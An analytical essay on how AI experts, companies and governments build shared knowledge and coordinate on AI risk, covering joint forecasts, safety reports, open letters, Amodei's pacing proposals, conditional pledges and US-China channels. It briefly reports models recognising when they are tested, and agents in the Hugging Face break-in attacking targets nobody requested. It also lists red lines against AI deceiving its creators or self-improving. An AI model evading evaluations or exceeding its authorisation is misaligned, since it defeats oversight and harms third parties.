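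If mathematics counts as science, the prediction failed more than two years early. Its authors could reply that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check proofs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, tested a kind of research without that advantage. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. The joint prediction could therefore still hold for research that is hard to check, but it wasn't limited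 to that.

### When opponents are wrong together

Readers trust a claim more when people who usually disagree both accept it. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the two sides are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose Ann and Ben are each right about 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so when they agree there is a 94 percent chance that they are right. If they rely on the same source for half of the questions, the chance falls to about 86 percent. If they always rely on the same source, it is 80 percent, the same as if Ann had signed alone.

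The two sides in the joint essay disagreed about the 2030s and beyond, but they had much the same information about 2025. They knew the same models and benchmarks and had spent months talking to each other. The side that expected faster progress had also become more cautious before signing. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, two to four years earlier than the dates in the essay.

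Many others made a similar mistake. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected someone to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and by the week before Alpöge's announcement they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

The six authors therefore had common belief about AI and science rather than common knowledge. An official can rely on a joint text to learn which claims neither camp will contest, but she needs other evidence to learn whether they are true. Putting the prediction in writing with a date was still useful, because neither side can now claim to have known better.

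The failure needn't bring the two sides any closer. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture given shortly before the August result, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. A proof about prime numbers isn't such a break, but *AI 2027* can treat it as a sign that one is near.

### Reports by large panels

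Six people can go through a text until each accepts every sentence, but this quickly becomes impossible as the group grows. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a given sentence, six people will all accept about half the sentences, while a hundred people will all accept about one in 38,000. Real experts influence each other, so the actual odds are somewhat better, but a large panel still has to either weaken its claims or stop requiring everyone to accept them.

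Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, to give policymakers a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, published in February 2026, describes how it was produced. A team of more than 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sent early drafts to outside specialists. They then sent a combined draft to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". They made no policy recommendations. They had full discretion over the content, and the report does not require everyone to accept its claims.

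Both sides of the joint essay contributed to the report. Kapoor was one of the writers, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Lifland was an informal reviewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed the draft. But a disclaimer at the front says the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. So, unlike with the joint essay, readers can't assume that Kapoor or Lifland agrees with any particular sentence. The writers' account of their process also doesn't mention any way for contributors to record dissent. The writers deal with disagreement by describing the range of possibilities, for example, that progress until 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

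The second edition leaves out topics such as bias and copyright, which the first covered, to concentrate on new risks from the most capable models. Its central theme is the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The edition also reports that models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested, which worsens the dilemma because tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. Since AI changes faster than an annual report can follow, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had published an update on capabilities in October 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and Bengio and colleagues added another on safeguards a month later.

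The United Nations has since set up a panel with a broader task. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its first report came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met for UN talks in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel said its work was an effort "to build a shared understanding of AI", and it too warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, so the same warning in both reports should not count as two independent opinions.

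### A proposal for real consensus

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that these reports gather the evidence in one place but don't get scientists to work through their disagreements until they share a conclusion. Bommasani found no established body doing that for AI policy and, writing before the UN panel existed, proposed that NeurIPS do it. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

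The model for such statements is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations founded in 1988. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by voting. When they can't, they express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and may set out rival interpretations. According to Bommasani, they also attach comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

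Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that try to build consensus, and a public debate with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Suitable first topics would be narrow questions that policy already depends on, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require, and whether a law should single out models by the amount of computing used to train them.

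One objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. The first reply is weaker, because climate scientists could compare their models with decades of temperature records, while nobody has a record of what happens after machines surpass people. Another problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in the answers. Bommasani thinks the conference could handle this the way it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest, but that may not reassure a policymaker who already suspects the industry of exaggerating or playing down the danger.

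### Whether consensus leaves only what is vague

Critics of consensus texts complain that everyone can sign them only because they say so little. The International AI Safety Report's forecast that progress may slow, continue or accelerate gives them some support, because it rules out almost nothing. The same is true of the joint essay's statement that it would not be surprising if AI failed at simple tasks. Bommasani mentions an agreement to judge openly released AI by the risk it adds to what already exists. Experts accept this principle but disagree about how large the added risk is, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

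The IPCC's critics complain instead that its contributors agree most easily on likely outcomes that can be quantified, so they may play down extreme ones. This would be a serious fault in a report on AI, because Bommasani finds that experts disagree most about extreme risks. A careful consensus process could produce precise statements about job losses and almost nothing about extinction, which readers might take as a sign that the risk of extinction is low.

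But statements of agreement don't have to be vague. The joint essay made at least one claim definite enough to be proved wrong, and it put the remaining disputes directly beneath the agreements, so readers could see where the agreement stopped. A larger panel could do the same by attaching dates and probabilities to its claims and letting named members dissent. It would then sometimes be wrong in public, which a body that depends on its authority may find hard to accept. Even a modest agreement can be useful to a legislator. One reader was grateful for the joint essay because it weakened the case of people who say that experts' disagreements are a reason to abandon caution.

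### Whether policymakers have changed their minds

There is little evidence that any of these texts has changed what policymakers believe. Nobody appears to have asked officials for their views before and after reading the joint essay, the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's report. British and Indian ministers praised the International AI Safety Report in forewords to its second edition, but they needed no persuading, because the British government had hosted the summit that commissioned the report and India was about to host the next one.

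The best precedent is the IPCC. Bommasani credits it with broad changes in how countries treat the climate, and links its reports to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But governments set up the IPCC partly because they were already considering a treaty. Its reports may either have convinced doubtful ministers or given those already convinced something to cite in negotiations.

The United States is a discouraging example. In a London speech at the time of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said her government wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Governments received the first edition of the International AI Safety Report at the Paris summit of February 2025, where Harris's successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The report didn't prevent this change, though an election explains it far better than anything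 in the report does. The second edition lists China among the countries that nominated experts, but not the United States.

Researchers could find out more by giving such a report to randomly chosen legislative staff a few months before the rest, then asking everyone how likely they think various harms are. They should also ask what the staff think their colleagues and other governments believe, because a minister who learns nothing new about AI from the report might still learn that her counterparts abroad have received the same warning.

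## Open letters and public commitments by AI developers

Everyone who signs an open letter accepts the whole text, unlike the contributors to the International AI Safety Report. The list of signatories shows who holds the view and how many do. As with the joint essay, the signatories can see each other's names, so their shared view can become common knowledge among them. An opinion poll can also show how many people hold a view, but its respondents don't know who the others are.

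Most open letters keep gaining signatures after publication. Someone who signs on the first day may see a few dozen names and never look again, so later signatories can't count on her knowing about them. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once. Readers also learn little from a missing name. An engineer's name may be missing because she disagrees with the letter, found it too weak, fears her manager or was never asked to sign.

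The best-known early example is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The signatories, who included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. After that, none of the three could assume that the others dismissed the danger. But they hadn't agreed on any particular action, and their companies kept competing.

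### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon then tried to get Google and OpenAI to accept these uses. On 26 February, employees of those two companies published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to stand together and refuse too. The employees wrote that the Pentagon was making each company afraid that its rival would accept. They added that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They described the letter's purpose as creating "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

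Their argument is right if the companies are in the same position as Dana and Eli, each willing to refuse if confident that the other will. But if Google would happily take a contract that OpenAI had turned down, knowing OpenAI's position wouldn't make Google refuse. This has happened before. In 2018, employees' objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Fortune, 2026). This is a good reason to organise at more than one company at once, but it also shows that if two companies refuse, the work may simply go to a third.

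The organisers verified signatures but let people keep their names off the public list. This helps people who would speak only if enough colleagues already had, like the members of the silent safety team, because each can add to the total without visibly going first. Readers who trust the organisers' checks still learn how many people hold the view, but not who they are, so two signatories at neighbouring desks may never find out about each other. Someone who hides her name has also risked less, so her signature is weaker evidence that she would resign over the contract.

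On the first day, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI signed. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450 signatures, about half of them with names, and by March there were nearly 900. The first day's signatories were about 0.08 percent of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company and at least 0.4 percent of OpenAI's workforce, which numbered fewer than 10,000. The share among people who build AI models was probably higher. Still, an executive could conclude only that hundreds of employees objected, far fewer than a majority.

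The employees could make their own opposition common knowledge, but not their leaders' intentions. Altman said the next day that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but companies with the same red lines can sign quite different contracts, and his statement left open how a contract would enforce them. According to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models, and wanted to keep the models in the cloud rather than install them in weapons. OpenAI later made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune reported a resignation over it. The February letter evidently hadn't settled the question at Google, where hundreds of AI researchers signed another letter in April, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI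 Work* (2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement had more signatories, many of them senior. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on engineering and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

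John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government gets involved, which the statement doesn't ask them to do.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that some of the names were a surprise, so at least one reader learned something from the list about where people stood. DW11 also wrote that no chief executives had signed, but Amodei was listed by 29 July. The total rose from 1,134 on 28 July, when Stan (2026) reported it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, to 1,171 a day later and 1,386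 by 19 September. By then the list also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

Someone could sign the statement without wanting AI to slow down, since its wording is that society "may need the option to buy time", and the tools would provide that option. Some signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race to survive. A CNN story, carried by ABC11 as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. A minister who read only that story would believe that more than a thousand insiders had agreed on a slowdown, and a signatory who met her couldn't tell whether she had read the story or the statement.

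The statement also didn't define "pacing". A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) took it to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed, in a particular country or worldwide. The paper suggested that it might be good for the United States to start alone, because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from or steal, and China would slow down too. Sutskever said in the September version of *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and that doing it badly could make things worse. The statement thus made it common knowledge that many senior people wanted the means to slow down, but left unclear when they would use them and in which countries.

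### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

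Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincerely worried about where competition was leading.

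Much of Coxon's warning concerned other people's beliefs. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there and used his own name, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's impression.

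X also shows everyone each post's view count. Repeat visits inflate the count, but a reader who sees 115 million views can be confident that her colleagues have heard the same warning, and that they can be confident she has heard it too. This makes the post closer to a public event than most reports on company websites.

### The endorsements of 12 September

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slower pace. The timing doesn't show that the resignation prompted the essay, though news reports put the two together. The essay gives two other reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more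 capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The essay is clearly connected to the July statement, which Amodei had signed and which he linked to when explaining what he meant by pacing.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

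Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". Each could see the earlier posts, and by the next morning news outlets had reported all of them together. After that, none of the four could easily tell his staff that he had to race because his rivals would never consider slowing down.

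But the other three hadn't signed Amodei's text, and a short post doesn't show which of its proposals they accepted. Over the next few days, statements by Amodei and Altman answered some questions and left others open:

| Question | What they had said by 16 September | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| What is pacing? | Amodei: taking enough time to make models safe, without halting training. Altman: progress that is still rapid but slower than it could be | How much slower, and how to measure it |
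| Who would check? | Anthropic and OpenAI would admit outside evaluators | Whether every other company would, and what would happen if an evaluator objected |
| What about China? | Amodei: democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead | How far ahead they are, and whether China would slow down too |

Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei had ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

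### Sacks's challenge and Trump's accord

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules in its favour, such as rules that burden smaller competitors. The midterm elections were less than two months away.

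This test is less decisive than it sounds. A company that honestly wants everyone to slow down may keep racing while it expects its rivals to race, just as Dana does when she isn't sure of Eli. If it doesn't slow down alone, that doesn't prove it was lying. Sacks's challenge is stronger for steps that would put a company at little disadvantage even if nobody followed. Altman partly accepted the challenge, saying that OpenAI didn't need a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and that it would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

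Not everyone in the industry agreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although Meta's chief scientist for AI had signed the July statement. Since a company's senior researchers and its chief executive can take different public positions, outsiders should be careful about treating either position as the company's.

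President Trump also pushed back, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that two weeks later he hosted the leaders of the big AI companies at the White House, where he and six firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

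Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown, attended and publicly supported the accord on oversight. He said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By the end of September, everyone involved knew that the others accepted audits in principle, but they had no comparable agreement about the speed of development.

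### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the decision.

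*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a sale that raised $81 billion. The timing could be read cynically, as Amodei waiting until investors had paid, or favorably, as Anthropic accepting the greater risk that a newly listed company takes when it disappoints investors.

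Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thought this was a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing how much of its lead a company might give up, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so much of the time wasn't lost. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to make a sacrifice than that it made the world safer.

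Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable ones during the first 14 days after training it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei saw this as a small first step towards a speed limit. He suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones:

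| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to AI that matches top human AI researchers (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

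Some critics found the offer absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h. Lifland would also prefer a pause, and then an attempt to negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. But he considers a 14-day wait worth having, partly as practice for longer ones. Lifland's view seems fairer, since a company that has never tried a waiting period can't know what a longer one would involve.

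Four days before the announcement, a former employee published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible one will see keeping it ahead as a moral duty. Zarkesh was disturbed by how good a reason Anthropic seemed to need before it would risk falling behind. The delay shows that Anthropic will accept some of that risk, but six weeks is short, and rivals can't see from outside whether a company has really postponed its training. The embedded evaluators could confirm the delay to rivals who trusted them.

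### The case against self-regulation

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but objects to the industry regulating itself, however sincere its leaders are. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slower race when Anthropic was winning it, wanted the government to impose practices Anthropic already followed, and wasn't worried enough to put off selling shares. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

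Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators are paid that much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and that if they are paid a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are meant to be checking. He thinks they are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes a critic who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic allows.

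Part of the reply is that Amodei never proposed to rely on voluntary measures alone. In September he asked governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. He thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only internally. He also wanted any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company trying to escape strict rules would usually want federal law to override state laws. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also burden the leading company most, and by Karpf's own account that was Anthropic.

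These replies weaken the charge of regulatory capture more than they weaken Karpf's main argument. A leader who fears being overtaken might still welcome a rule that slows everyone, and Anthropic can withdraw any of its promises until Congress passes a law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm, which wouldn't depend on the companies' consent.

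Amodei has a different explanation of why voluntary promises might last. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI said it would copy the embedded evaluators, and Altman credited Amodei with the idea. But falling months behind is a bigger sacrifice than admitting evaluators, and competition for staff may not persuade a company to make it.

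Karpf also remarks that nobody can read Amodei neutrally, because people interpret him according to whether they think he is the responsible one or a salesman. Everyone may know that he made a promise, and know that everyone else knows, but still disagree about whether he will keep it.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

Sacks challenged companies to slow down alone. A company could more easily make a conditional pledge, promising to slow down if enough others make the same promise. Treaties often work this way. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined.

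Suppose Dana and Eli can each sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign, and that they will both race otherwise. In the coordination problem, each company gets 4 if both sign and 0 otherwise. Dana can't lose by signing, because she never has to slow down alone. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as both keep the pledge. She would refuse only in the deadlock, where she gets 5 if both race and 4 if both slow down. So we learn more from a refusal to sign than from a failure to slow down alone, because an executive who turns down a clear and enforceable conditional pledge can't explain it by saying that her rivals would race ahead.

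Signing a pledge is limited evidence that a company will keep it, because a company facing a prisoner's dilemma would sign and then be tempted to cheat, so such a pledge needs inspectors or penalties. Amodei made a related point when he called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI development.

The wording of the condition also matters, because if Dana says "we will slow down when Eli does" and Eli says the same about Dana, both can race forever without breaking their word. The pledge should instead take effect once enough companies have signed, on a date that all of them know. Each company must also be able to see that the others know the condition has been met, or it may hesitate to slow down.

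The companies would have to decide how many signatures a pledge needs to take effect. If five companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of signing, a pledge that requires all five has about a 59 percent chance of taking effect. Requiring at least four raises the chance to about 92 percent, but the fifth company may then keep racing while the others wait. After Zuckerberg's comments in September, a pledge that required every large American developer would probably have failed, and one without Meta would have left the others worrying about what Meta was doing.

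Amodei's plan has some of this structure, since Anthropic took the first step alone and left the later ones until other companies and governments joined. But he didn't say how many companies would be enough, or how much Anthropic would slow down if they did. Irving's proposal reverses the order. A company would pause first and resume if nobody followed, so it would accept some loss before learning what the others would do.

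The condition could also involve China. American companies could promise to slow down as long as they stayed, say, six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, which would address Sacks's worry that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. They would have to agree beforehand on who measures the lead and how. Otherwise any company wanting to speed up again could announce that the lead was gone.

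## Private talks and official forums

Companies that want to slow down together have to decide how much slower to go, who will measure China's lead, and what to do if a model escapes. These questions are hard to settle in posts on X, so people try to settle them in structured dialogue channels, which are recurring or designed exchanges with set participants, rules and a purpose. A meeting creates common knowledge among the people in the room, because each of them can see that the others heard the same thing. People outside learn only what the participants choose to publish, and may not know that the meeting took place.

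### Talks between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a standing channel. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found.

The companies had more direct talks in 2026. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. So three of the four companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing on 12 September were already talking before Amodei published his essay. Readers who followed the endorsements as they appeared couldn't have known that. Lehane didn't disclose what any of the companies had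 agreed to do.

### Chinese and American scientists

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts "Track 2", to distinguish them from "Track 1" talks between governments. The experts speak for themselves, so they can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. Several institutions run such talks between American and Chinese experts. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convenes some of them.

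The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), the best-documented series of talks, publishes its conclusions. It brings together leading scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each meeting ended with a statement that participants could sign. Yao signed the first three, and Hinton signed the second and third.

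The Beijing statement drew "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists several, including systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. It proposes requiring developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross these lines, and suggests that countries could deny market access to those who don't comply.

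These statements made it common knowledge among the signatories that eminent scientists in both countries would accept the same prohibitions. The statements don't seem to have restrained developers much. Two and a half years after the Beijing meeting, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was "starting to happen" across the industry. People still direct that work, so companies may not have crossed the line on autonomous self-improvement, but they have moved a long way towards it.

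The signatures also don't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind. Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks before he signed any of the statements. The organisers wanted scientists who took extreme risks seriously, and such people could have signed similar texts without attending the meetings.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, US and Chinese economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and at the end of it both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis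 communications.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate announcements. The American one describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead, so both governments probably mean the same thing. But an official who understood "super intelligence" as researchers use the term could decide that an accident with one of today's models didn't need reporting.

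The channel was still mostly a plan in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries had launched the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. It added that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

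Those details determine how much either side can learn when the channel is silent. Suppose an American official thinks a Chinese company has a 20 percent chance of having a serious AI incident this year. If China would report nine in ten such incidents, a year without an alert should lower her estimate to about 2 percent. If it would report only one in ten, she should still think the chance is about 18 percent. A clear rule about what each side must report could therefore reassure both even if neither ever used the line. Amodei praised the channel in his November essay. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before they need the line in an emergency.

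### The summits and the UN

Governments meet at the AI summits, with companies and researchers as guests. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the main statement.

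The Seoul promise offers some evidence that a summit can change what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so it didn't cause those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework or a draft in February 2025, around the deadline set by the Paris summit. The deadline probably made them publish sooner, but we can't infer much from that about whether their executives became more worried.

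Safety was less central at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. AI Safety Connect, a group that meets twice a year alongside the summits and the UN General Assembly, held a session on coordination there (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a much wider membership. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly created it as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. It cannot make rules. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting devoted to AI governance.

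Six months of consultation before the meeting produced more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. A safety researcher who assumes that foreign ministries share her priorities therefore has reason to reconsider. Because the submissions came before the meeting, they can't show whether it changed anyone's views. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

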